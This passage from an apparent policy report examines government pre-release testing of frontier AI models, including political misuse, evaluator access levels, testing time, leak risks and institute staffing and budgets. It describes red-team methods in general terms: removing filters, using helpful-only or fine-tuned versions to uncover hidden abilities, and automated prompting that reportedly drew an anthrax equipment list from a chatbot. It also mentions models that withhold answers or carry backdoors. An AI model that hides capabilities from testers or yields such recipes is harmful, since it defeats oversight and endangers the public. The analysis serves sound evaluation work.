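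Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this danger when Trump signed the June order. He warned that giving officials a say over trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By July he thought events had proved him right. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody outside knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. He opposes drug-style licensing of AI but thinks it would at least force officials to decide on technical grounds and explain their decisions.

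Concern about de facto licensing extends beyond libertarians. The progressive Center for American Progress describes the administration's approach that way, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation.

Londoño also concludes that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the supposedly voluntary tests. The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had let the government test the model.

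Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) is better evidence that officials will use a security power against a company they are quarrelling with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to drop his concerns that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in department work.

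The courts have split over the label. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would restrict Claude in ways that stopped it from doing necessary work.

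National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the same reasoning against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. One part of the government might then ask a developer to make its model refuse more requests, while another treated refusals as a risk.

This dispute began months before the June order, and no pre-release test played a part in it. If government testing ended, officials could still put pressure on companies through the supply chain label, export controls and their power as a large customer. But testing could give them another way to do so, because a hostile official could cite a minor weakness in a disfavoured company's model and overlook the same weakness in a favoured company's.

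Several safeguards could reduce the danger. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks, sets clear limits on officials and gives companies a way to challenge decisions. He also objects to restrictions imposed without a public explanation. In comments on a bill about AI standards, the Cato Institute suggests limiting the requirements to a list of catastrophic harms and keeping them neutral about the opinions in a model's output.

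That neutrality matters because models produce speech. In the newsletter that Encode republished, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government approval before release could conflict with the US constitution's ban on prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. A much narrower American scheme requires former national security officials to submit their books for review before publication, and the Center for Data Innovation points out that this has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

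Others would keep the tester's role advisory. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, favours voluntary sharing of models with CAISI a few weeks before release, because it fears that a government with the power to block models could demand political concessions for letting them through. Toner also prefers that the agencies that have to prepare get early access rather than a veto. But making the scheme voluntary doesn't by itself remove the government's leverage, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, even though it had no legal duty to do so.

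Requiring officials to publish their reasons would probably have helped most in the Fable 5 case. The Commerce Department would have had to say what the bypass allowed attackers to do, and other experts could have checked whether weaker models already allowed it. A right of appeal gives a company less protection when the law is broadly worded. Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon in court, but it lost because the law the Pentagon had used was so broad. A short list of specific harms would restrain officials more than a general power to protect national security, even one that courts can review.

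Frazier and Rozenshtein think the risk is worth taking. They argue that without an agreed process, the government will still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that vary by case. After a serious attack, it would improvise under pressure, when officials are most likely to overreach.

### The tests miss the models that nobody hands over

Voluntary testing puts a burden on careful developers that careless ones can avoid. Just Security says the June order's main flaw is that compliance is voluntary. According to Delo, no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about dangerous capabilities or safety incidents, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress.

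Legislation could close this gap for developers within a government's reach, which would help the United States more than Britain. Delo cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from a British developer. A British law could still impose duties on foreign companies that sell in Britain, as the EU does in its own market, but a company could choose not to sell there.

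Testing is harder to extend to models from abroad. China's government has extensive powers over its own companies, but Delo reports that the government has spread supervision of AI across several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to test advanced models. Many of the best Chinese specialists work in private research institutes that cannot demand access. So even if Beijing agreed to share test results with other governments, it might have few to share.

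Testing the leading American models still helps defend against untested models, because those tend to catch up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon reach similar capabilities. If a tester finds in January that a leading model can break into hospital networks, and other developers are four to seven months behind, hospitals have until about May to repair the weaknesses before less cautious developers offer the same ability. Testing the leading models gives this early warning only about capabilities. A test of Claude does not show how well a Chinese model's safeguards work or how that model behaves when it acts alone. There is also no early warning if the most capable model belongs to a developer that refuses tests.

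Published weights make an early test more valuable. Suppose Kestrel's developer plans to publish the weights in March. If an institute discovers the threat to hospitals in February, it can ask the developer to wait while the hospitals make repairs. If it discovers the threat in April, it can only warn the hospitals, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The February test should also be harsher than usual. Users can train the safeguards away, so the institute has to find out what Kestrel can do without them, and what it could do after some extra training.

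Testing is also harder to require when a model's weights are published for anyone to download. A government can order a company to suspend a service, but fining a publisher doesn't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The publisher may be a foreign firm or a university with no sales in the country. Other people can alter the model and publish their own versions, making it unclear who should have submitted those versions for testing. In the United States, the free speech objection would probably also be strongest for these models, because a court might see publishing a file as closer to publishing a book than to running a commercial service.

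A government could still require domestic developers to submit models for testing before publishing the weights, and this seems worthwhile for the most capable ones. When weights are published abroad, it mostly has to download and test the model after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. That is too late to influence publication, but the results can still help defenders know what to expect.

### How the remedies conflict

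Only the danger of political misuse applies to all government testing. Even a tester with no power over releases learns things that officials could use against a company, though the danger is much greater when they can also delay a product. The timing objection applies to schemes in which testing starts only at release, and the delay objection mainly to those that make the developer wait for the government. The objection about uncooperative domestic developers applies to voluntary testing, while foreign models and weights published abroad are a problem for any government that tests alone.

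The remedies can't simply be added together, because some of them make another problem worse.

| Change | What it improves | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Test during training as well as before release | Finds dangers in models that never go on sale | Takes more of the developer's time and gives officials influence over its research |
| Test alongside the developer's own final checks | Reduces or avoids delay | Officials may test a version that later changes |
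| Make testing compulsory | Reaches developers at home that would have declined | Gives politicians a stronger lever |
| Publish reasons and allow appeals | Makes political decisions easier to detect | Can slow a decision or reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it |
| Keep the tester's role advisory | Limits politicians' power to delay a release | Leaves developers free to ignore the findings |

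Compulsory testing under a secret standard would be particularly bad because it would give officials more power over the companies without letting anyone else see how that power is used. If Congress makes testing compulsory, the same law should require officials to give public reasons for their decisions and give companies a right of appeal.

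## The access testers need

A law that made testing compulsory would still have to specify what access developers must give testers. A tester who can only send questions to a finished product learns far less than one who can retrain the model or read the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

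### What each form of access reveals

In the most basic form of access, the tester sends requests through the ordinary service, as a customer would, and reads the answers. This is the right way to learn what customers will get, and it can expose ways around the safeguards, but it measures the model's capabilities poorly because a filter may block an answer the model could have given. The service may also limit the number of requests, leaving the tester with too few answers for reliable statistics.

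A developer can remove a model's safeguards in two ways. It can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers, and it can supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse requests. The AI Security Institute wants the helpful-only version for its capability tests and the version customers will use for its safeguard tests. Even with the safeguards off, testers can't try every question, and questioning is an unreliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently.

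Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If testers can read the raw text, they can often tell whether a model failed because it couldn't produce the answer or because it withheld it. They may also spot a dangerous plan that doesn't appear in the final answer. But the text can be misleading, as the reported complaints from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest.

A tester who is allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further) can find out what a determined user could turn it into. This matters most when users will be able to do the same, because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or plans to publish the weights. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, which gives testers a limited view of the model's insides, whereas "black-box" access shows them only its inputs and outputs.

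Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. Suppose Kestrel gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 99% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the likelihoods of its successive pieces, without waiting for it to appear. The chance of getting the same dangerous advice is at least that high, since the model could also give it in other words.

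"White-box" access gives testers access to a model's internal workings. They can watch the numbers inside the model change as it processes a question, look for patterns associated with lying, and alter those numbers to see whether a hidden ability appears. On models with published weights, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning the model had not revealed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a model with private weights, so the benefit for those models is likely but unproven. Testers don't need a copy of the weights, because the developer can let them run these experiments on its own computers.

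The developer's documents help testers decide where to look. They may describe the training data, the tools and instructions the released model will have, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* warns that it is very hard to assess whether a model has unforeseen or dangerous capabilities without knowing what is in the training data. Even a little information can be useful. OpenAI once told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but did not share those results. METR could be more confident in its work, although it had to take OpenAI's word.

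Documents can't replace access to the model. Even a tester who has read the entire training set would find some weaknesses very hard to detect by questioning the model. The AI Security Institute also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during a test, because they know best how to get good performance out of their model.

### Three proposed levels

The EU's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. It allows for three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) for each.

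| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Question it before release, with filters on or off; use helpful-only and half-trained versions; read its reasoning | Broad topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, and how well the safeguards perform | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
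| AL2 (state of the art) | Also fine-tune it, see log-probabilities and see how the filters respond | Also how the developer ran its own tests, and the settings of the model's tools | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 (more innovative) | Also examine and alter its internal workings, and test the filters separately | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the thresholds at which filters act | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

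They want more access mainly because it reduces mistakes, but they don't demand AL3 every time because deeper access creates more risk of leaks and takes up more of the developer's staff time. With more access, testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and with more context and repeated tests they are also less likely to exaggerate one. Governments and customers can then put more trust in the result.

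They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today. Developers have at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how a model picks its words. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they had already failed. But no developer seems to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

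The scheme has some weak points. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, so developers may already be giving more access in private than the levels assume. The match with the EU code is their own reading. They also say AL1 gives testers too little time to repeat tests, yet they set the same minimum of 20 working days for AL1 and AL2.

Choosing the access level by the model's risk is also circular, because the test is supposed to determine that risk. A developer that underestimates its model's risk will offer AL1, the level least likely to reveal the mistake. One way to address this is to start with AL1 and let testers ask for AL2 if they find something worrying, much as UK AISI planned to move from light tests to more intensive ones.

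### What a refusal shows

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Kestrel could help a novice with dangerous biology. The tester asks about one step in growing a pathogen, and Kestrel refuses.

A tester who uses the ordinary service and gets no useful answer from Kestrel can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, Kestrel's training made it refuse, or Kestrel was unable to give a useful answer. A different wording might get an answer.

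At AL1 the tester switches off the filters and asks again. If Kestrel still refuses, the tester asks the helpful-only version. A good answer from that version means that Kestrel has the knowledge and that only its safeguards keep that knowledge from the public. If the answer is poor, the tester reads the reasoning for signs that Kestrel could have given a better one. The tester can also check the half-trained versions. If one of them answered better than the finished model, either later training removed the knowledge or the finished model is answering worse than it can.

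At AL2 the tester can give Kestrel some extra training on biology questions and then ask again. If a small amount of training produces a big improvement, Kestrel probably had most of the knowledge already. The tester has to score Kestrel on questions that weren't used in the training, or the result will exaggerate its ability. The tester can also see how the filter rated the original request. If the filter only just blocked it, a slightly different wording would probably get through.

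At AL3 the tester can examine Kestrel's internal activity while it fails to answer and check whether the developer removed the relevant material from the training data. If Kestrel never trained on that material, extra training doesn't help, and its internal activity shows no sign of concealment, then it very probably lacks the knowledge. Testers can learn little more than this from a poor answer.

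Even if Kestrel answers a question well, it may not help a novice, who, unlike a specialist, may not know what to ask or notice a mistake in the reply. The AI Security Institute suggests taking the test questions from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. Because volunteers shouldn't attempt the dangerous task itself, it also suggests using a harmless substitute and having specialists check that the two are comparable. The best evidence would come from an uplift study, which takes weeks. A tester with complete access to Kestrel's internal workings but only five days to use it could learn what information Kestrel can provide, but probably not how much that information would help a novice.

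### Time as a form of access

Under the EU code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and UK AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No developer appeared to have given anyone more than 20 working days. The 30-day window in the US order of June 2026 contains about 21 working days, so a developer that offered all of it would roughly meet the EU minimum.

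In a few days, testers can run their existing automated tests, try known ways around the safeguards and find obvious weaknesses. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong. A full 30 days gives them time to do all of this, have specialists work with the model by hand and perhaps run a small uplift study if they have already recruited the participants.

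An early test shows how testers spend their time. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British institutes then called themselves, jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might have made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the instructions and the test environment, ran the full set, and found a few more bugs when they reviewed the results. They warned that users, with more time, would probably discover better techniques than the testers had.

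That kind of preparation can change the result. In the biology tests, the model mostly scored well below human experts when it worked alone, but sometimes beat them when the American staff gave it specialist software, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Testers without time to set up the software would have reported only the lower scores.

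The UK AI Security Institute tries to do as much as possible before a model arrives, so that staff can spend the testing period on the model itself. They write the tests, agree how to score them, and draft and approve an outline of the report. The institute calls this preregistration, after the scientific practice of publishing plans before an experiment. It helps less when a model does something nobody planned for, and those cases may matter most.

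Testers can also ask for the model earlier, but an early version may differ from the one the public gets. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet warned that an updated version might give different results, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated the warning in their December report on OpenAI's o1. If Kestrel's developer improves its safeguards a week before the launch, a test from the previous month may underrate them, and if the developer makes the model better at programming instead, the test may understate the danger.

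The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to stand in for the final one. It admits that nobody yet knows how to define "similar enough". A sensible compromise would be to measure capabilities on the early version, repeat a sample of those tests on the final one to check that the results hold, and leave most safeguard testing until the end. The developer would have to deliver the final version at least a few days before launch and tell the testers what has changed.

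Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Log-probabilities, for instance, give a reliable estimate from fewer attempts. Documents help less, because testers won't have time to read them. Testers also benefit from keeping access to the same version after release, even once the developer has replaced it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test and check the result.

### How the promises of 2023 fared

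In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced on 12 June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He gave no date and did not mention versions without safeguards, and the promise was loose enough that a company could arguably have kept it by giving officials priority access to a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

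The details took a long time to settle. Before the Bletchley summit that autumn, Politico quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company was still working them out and was discussing access through its API, the connection that customers' software uses. A company can offer a helpful-only model through an API as easily as an ordinary one, so this did not rule out deeper access, but the spokesperson did not promise it.

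On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, whether the institute had seen the models that leading developers were about to release, and whether those developers had made changes at its request. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records her reply that the institute was testing models both before and after release, but that she could not name them because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She did not say whether any developer had changed a model.

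Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed a test before release, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. This account comes from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The report is compatible with Donelan's answer, which would be true if the institute had tested even one unreleased model. The committee worried that the report, "if true", meant the institute could not do the job it was set up for. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested and what the developers had changed as a result, and to name any company that had refused access.

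The published statement from the Bletchley Park session did not commit any company to hand over a particular model, so the committee's view that a refusal would contravene what the companies had reportedly agreed there seems too strong. Meta had not joined the June pledge of early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had, and ten months was a long time to wait for it. *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that Donelan's department did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models it was promised.

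Firmer evidence came that June, when Anthropic launched the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that UK AISI had tested it beforehand. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure rare and understood that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute shared its results with its US counterpart under an agreement between the two governments, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic Launches Newest AI Model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

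It isn't clear how much access this first test involved. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that it was as shallow as possible, on the grounds that Anthropic would have mentioned anything more. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, which suggested that UK AISI did not have them. This inference rests on what Anthropic didn't say, and companies leave things out for many reasons. But the concern it raised was sound, because a tester with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users, with far more time and better techniques, later find.

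The joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1 followed in the autumn, and both developers received the initial findings before release. By December 2024, about eighteen months after Sunak's speech, all three companies had apparently let UK AISI test an unreleased model, although the evidence for Google DeepMind comes only from press reports. Access then deepened. UK AISI later wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

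So the companies did roughly what they had promised, but late, and for the first year outsiders had almost no way to check. The companies also remained free to stop submitting models for pre-release tests. Anthropic skipped the UK tests for Mythos 5.1, five months after it gave UK AISI the Mythos preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

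### Weights, trade secrets and leaks

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. The weights are their most valuable asset, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. Deeper access can also reveal secrets even if nobody copies the weights. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who can see a model's internal workings might reconstruct parts of it, perhaps including some of the weights.

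Evaluators can also reveal trade secrets from memory. One who examines OpenAI's training methods in March and Anthropic's in June may pass on something useful without meaning to. Documents about how a developer selects its training data would be valuable to a competitor. Information about safeguards is dangerous because attackers could use a list of successful attacks as instructions. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to commit a crime. Every test also takes time from staff who would otherwise be preparing the launch.

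The usual way to prevent theft is to keep the model on the developer's computers. Testers can connect through a special API that lets them fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity but not copy the weights. They can also work on the developer's premises, where the company can vet visitors, escort them and show them sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Many other industries already receive inspectors this way.

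Confidentiality rules deal with much of the rest. A developer can ask testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, give them accounts that expire on a fixed date, restrict each person to the files they need and log what they open. It can redact details that don't affect a test's conclusions. One employee can handle the testers' questions, and with agreed standards for access, the two sides wouldn't have to negotiate new terms for every model. One such standard, AEF-1, already sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

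Testers take precautions of their own. The AI Security Institute gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, restricts information to listed people who need it, and regularly has specialists try to break into its systems.

Testers have secrets to protect too. Keeping the model on the developer's computers helps protect its weights, but it may also let the developer record the test questions and train the next model on them. The institute therefore asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. These needs conflict most in classified tests, because officials are unlikely to type secret questions about weapons into a company's ordinary computers, and the company may not want its weights on government computers.

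A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, could let a test run without the tester or the developer seeing the other's data. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, could let a developer prove facts about its training data without revealing the data itself. Neither is ready for routine use on this scale. Both need to become more efficient for very large computations, and enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once.

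Charnock and colleagues think that leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that existing safeguards can handle most of the risk at AL2. They are probably right about deliberate leaks, but accidents are harder to dismiss after UK AISI's incident in July 2026. A developer could fairly ask to inspect an institute's security before giving it a helpful-only model that it can fine-tune. If the institute passes, fear of leaks is no longer a good reason to limit it to a week of questions through the ordinary service.

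## The staff, money and independence testers need

Deep access is useful only to testers who have the expertise to use it. A team that has never trained a model gains little from permission to fine-tune one, and a team without a biologist can't tell a working recipe for a pathogen from one that only looks plausible. Governments have to compete for these specialists with the developers, who pay much better. Many of the best candidates have worked for the companies whose models they would be testing.

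### The skills a test team needs

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four specialists at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. This kind of work requires staff who between them can design the attack, run it thousands of times, and judge whether the recipe would work.

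Machine-learning researchers design the tests and try to get the model's best performance. They need to know how developers build and train frontier models, because a low score may come from clumsy instructions rather than a lack of ability. The AI Security Institute selects candidates for one research post partly on their knowledge of how frontier models are designed, trained and evaluated.

Engineers build the systems that run the tests. An agent test may need a simulated company network, many copies of it running at once, and a record of every step the agent takes. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert mentions experience with large models and with distributed computing, which spreads one job over many machines. Engineers also have to seal and monitor the test environment, as the institute's July 2026 incident showed.

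Cyber specialists make the targets realistic and can tell whether a model found a real weakness or a mistake in the set-up. Biology specialists write the questions and marking rubrics, and they know which laboratory steps beginners usually fail at. Without them, a machine-learning researcher marking the biology answers would be misled almost as easily as the novice in the test.

Some staff also need clearance to handle secrets. According to the advert *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, every recruit must pass a criminal record check and the British government's baseline security check. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a further counter-terrorist check, and some jobs need higher clearance still.

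Security vetting can limit what some recruits work on. According to the advert, the institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, and Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is American. But higher clearance usually requires several years' residence in Britain, so a talented recruit who has just moved there may not be allowed to see the secret part of a test. The institute can have uncleared staff build the system and cleared specialists write the secret questions and read the answers, but there may then be too few cleared specialists when several models arrive at once.

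### How Britain recruited in 2023

When Ian Hogarth took over the British task force in June 2023, the science department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI research. The total was more than 50 years in its first progress report, published on 7 September after 11 weeks, and 150 in its second, published on 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

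Total years of experience is a crude measure, because fifty years could mean five veterans or 25 people just out of university, and neither report gives a headcount. The total also leaves out what the experience was in, so a team could score well without anyone who understood biological weapons. Some senior recruits kept other jobs, including Yarin Gal, the research director, who remained an associate professor at Oxford. Still, the department had gone from almost no expertise to a research team in under five months.

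The early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI. In October the task force announced that it had hired Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence. Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been his hardest task, and that it could compete for them on mission but not on pay.

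The mission attracted people such as Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took his first government job, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. He had expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind, because he thought most of it was better done inside a developer, with its deeper access and larger scale. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, calls that "a bad take" and argues that independent research matters.

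By the end of October, the task force had 11 partner organisations, which supplied skills it had not yet hired for. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks, and Apollo Research worked on the danger that models might deceive the people in charge of them. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two co-founders to develop tests of models' social effects. ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

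The task force's advisory board brought in more outside expertise. Besides the three national security officials, it included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, from which ARC Evals took its name. The field was so small that he had ties to both a task force partner and a company whose models the task force hoped to test.

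Hogarth also needed someone who knew how to get things done in government. The task force's first director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office.

### Staff, pay and budget since then

UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Two years later, according to The New York Times, it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The second figure seems to include non-technical staff, so the research team may not have tripled.

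The institute could hardly have grown this fast under ordinary civil service rules. British departments normally have to fill posts by open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions for urgent needs and highly specialist skills, for a fixed period, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists one such exception, the 24-month appointment of the institute's Head of Testing.

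The AI Security Institute's pay is also unusual. Its *Cyber Security Researcher* advert offers £85,000 to £135,000, depending on level, and about half of that is a "technical talent allowance" on top of the normal salary. Developers still pay more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has been effective at recruiting top technical talent into government. They call the technical staff its most critical asset and warn ministers not to overstretch them with extra work, such as funding research or introducing AI into public services.

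The science department, DSIT, allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million in each of the next four years. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years the institute would receive it. If the money were spread evenly over the last three years of the plan, the institute's budget would be £100 million in each of those years.

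### The condition of the American centre

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That ratio is consistent with the planned £60 million, which is worth about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new British funding will widen the gap.

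At British pay rates, CAISI's $10 million budget would employ roughly 68 researchers and leave nothing for computing, travel or outside specialists. A UK AISI research scientist on £85,000 costs the department another £24,624 in pension contributions, for a total of about $147,000. American specialists usually cost more, so CAISI could probably hire fewer.

The two budgets leave out part of each country's testing effort, though. CAISI can call on experts from other agencies, and under the June order the NSA runs the classified side of cyber testing with its own money. UK AISI also works with Britain's security agencies. Even on a small budget, CAISI did useful work, carrying out more than 40 evaluations by May.

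Its leadership has been less stable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Other staff have left. Britain's AI Security Institute was also looking for a new leader in 2026. Its *Director AISI* advert was circulating in June, but by November it had two directors.

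CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, after White House officials told it to in June. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The most controversial change is in who the staff answer to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that an office of the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry.

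Defenders of the arrangement say closeness to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. This is a serious argument, because a test result is useless if it never reaches anyone who can act on it, and a unit with $10 million and no permanent director is easy to ignore. Britain's task force also benefited from direct access to the Prime Minister.

The British government announced Hogarth's reporting line, and his task force published regular accounts of its work. CAISI's arrangement with the White House, by contrast, is informal and has no published terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House only reads the centre's findings or also edits them. The White House could get most of the benefits the arrangement's defenders describe by putting it in writing and letting the centre publish again.

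CAISI's purpose has also become less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluations or hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that the centre has access to classified knowledge. But it will struggle to recruit specialists if it can't explain the purpose of their work or let them publish it.

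### The work that one developer creates

Anthropic released models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and 28 September 2026. Suppose a government institute had tested each for a full 30 days before release. This is only an illustration, because the June order covers only models above its cyber threshold, and nobody outside the government knows which of these five would qualify.

| Release | Dates of a 30-day test | Days shared with another test |
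|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 10 May to 8 June | 0 |
| 24 July | 24 June to 23 July | 0 |
| 1 September | 2 to 31 August | 9 |
| 22 September | 23 August to 21 September | 30 |
| 28 September | 29 August to 27 September | 24 |

The five tests total 150 model-days (one model under test for one day) over 141 calendar days, so on average the institute would be testing slightly more than one Anthropic model at any time.

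Although the average is lower, the institute would have three models at once between 29 and 31 August and two for most of September. With only one team, it would finish the third model on 31 August and could not start the fourth until the next day. The release planned for 22 September would slip to 1 October, and the one planned for 28 September to 31 October. To avoid such queues, an institute has to employ enough people for its busiest weeks.

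Over the whole period, staff would have only 24 days without a model to test, in which they would have to write new tests, repair old ones, finish reports and take holidays. Hiring more people without regard to their specialty would be of limited help, because a cyber specialist with a free week can't mark the biology answers.

If two other developers released models as often as Anthropic, the total for all three companies would be 450 model-days, or more than three models at a time on average. That would stretch even the British institute, since its 100 or so employees also do research, advise ministers and run the organisation.

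The institute could reduce the load by testing less. Two-week tests would cut Anthropic's total to 70 model-days, and only the last two tests would overlap. This is close to what UK AISI planned for models that show no large jump in capability. But a light test may miss a large jump, and the people who have to notice the warning signs have the least time. Shared software also helps, because institutes that use the same software can more easily divide the tests between them. The institute has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

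### Staff who come from the companies and may return

Governments have to hire many of their experts on frontier models from the companies that build the models. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director Talent Operations* advert describes a specialist team that seeks out researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies. Jade Leung, for example, went from OpenAI to become UK AISI's chief technology officer. On 23 September 2026 she became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

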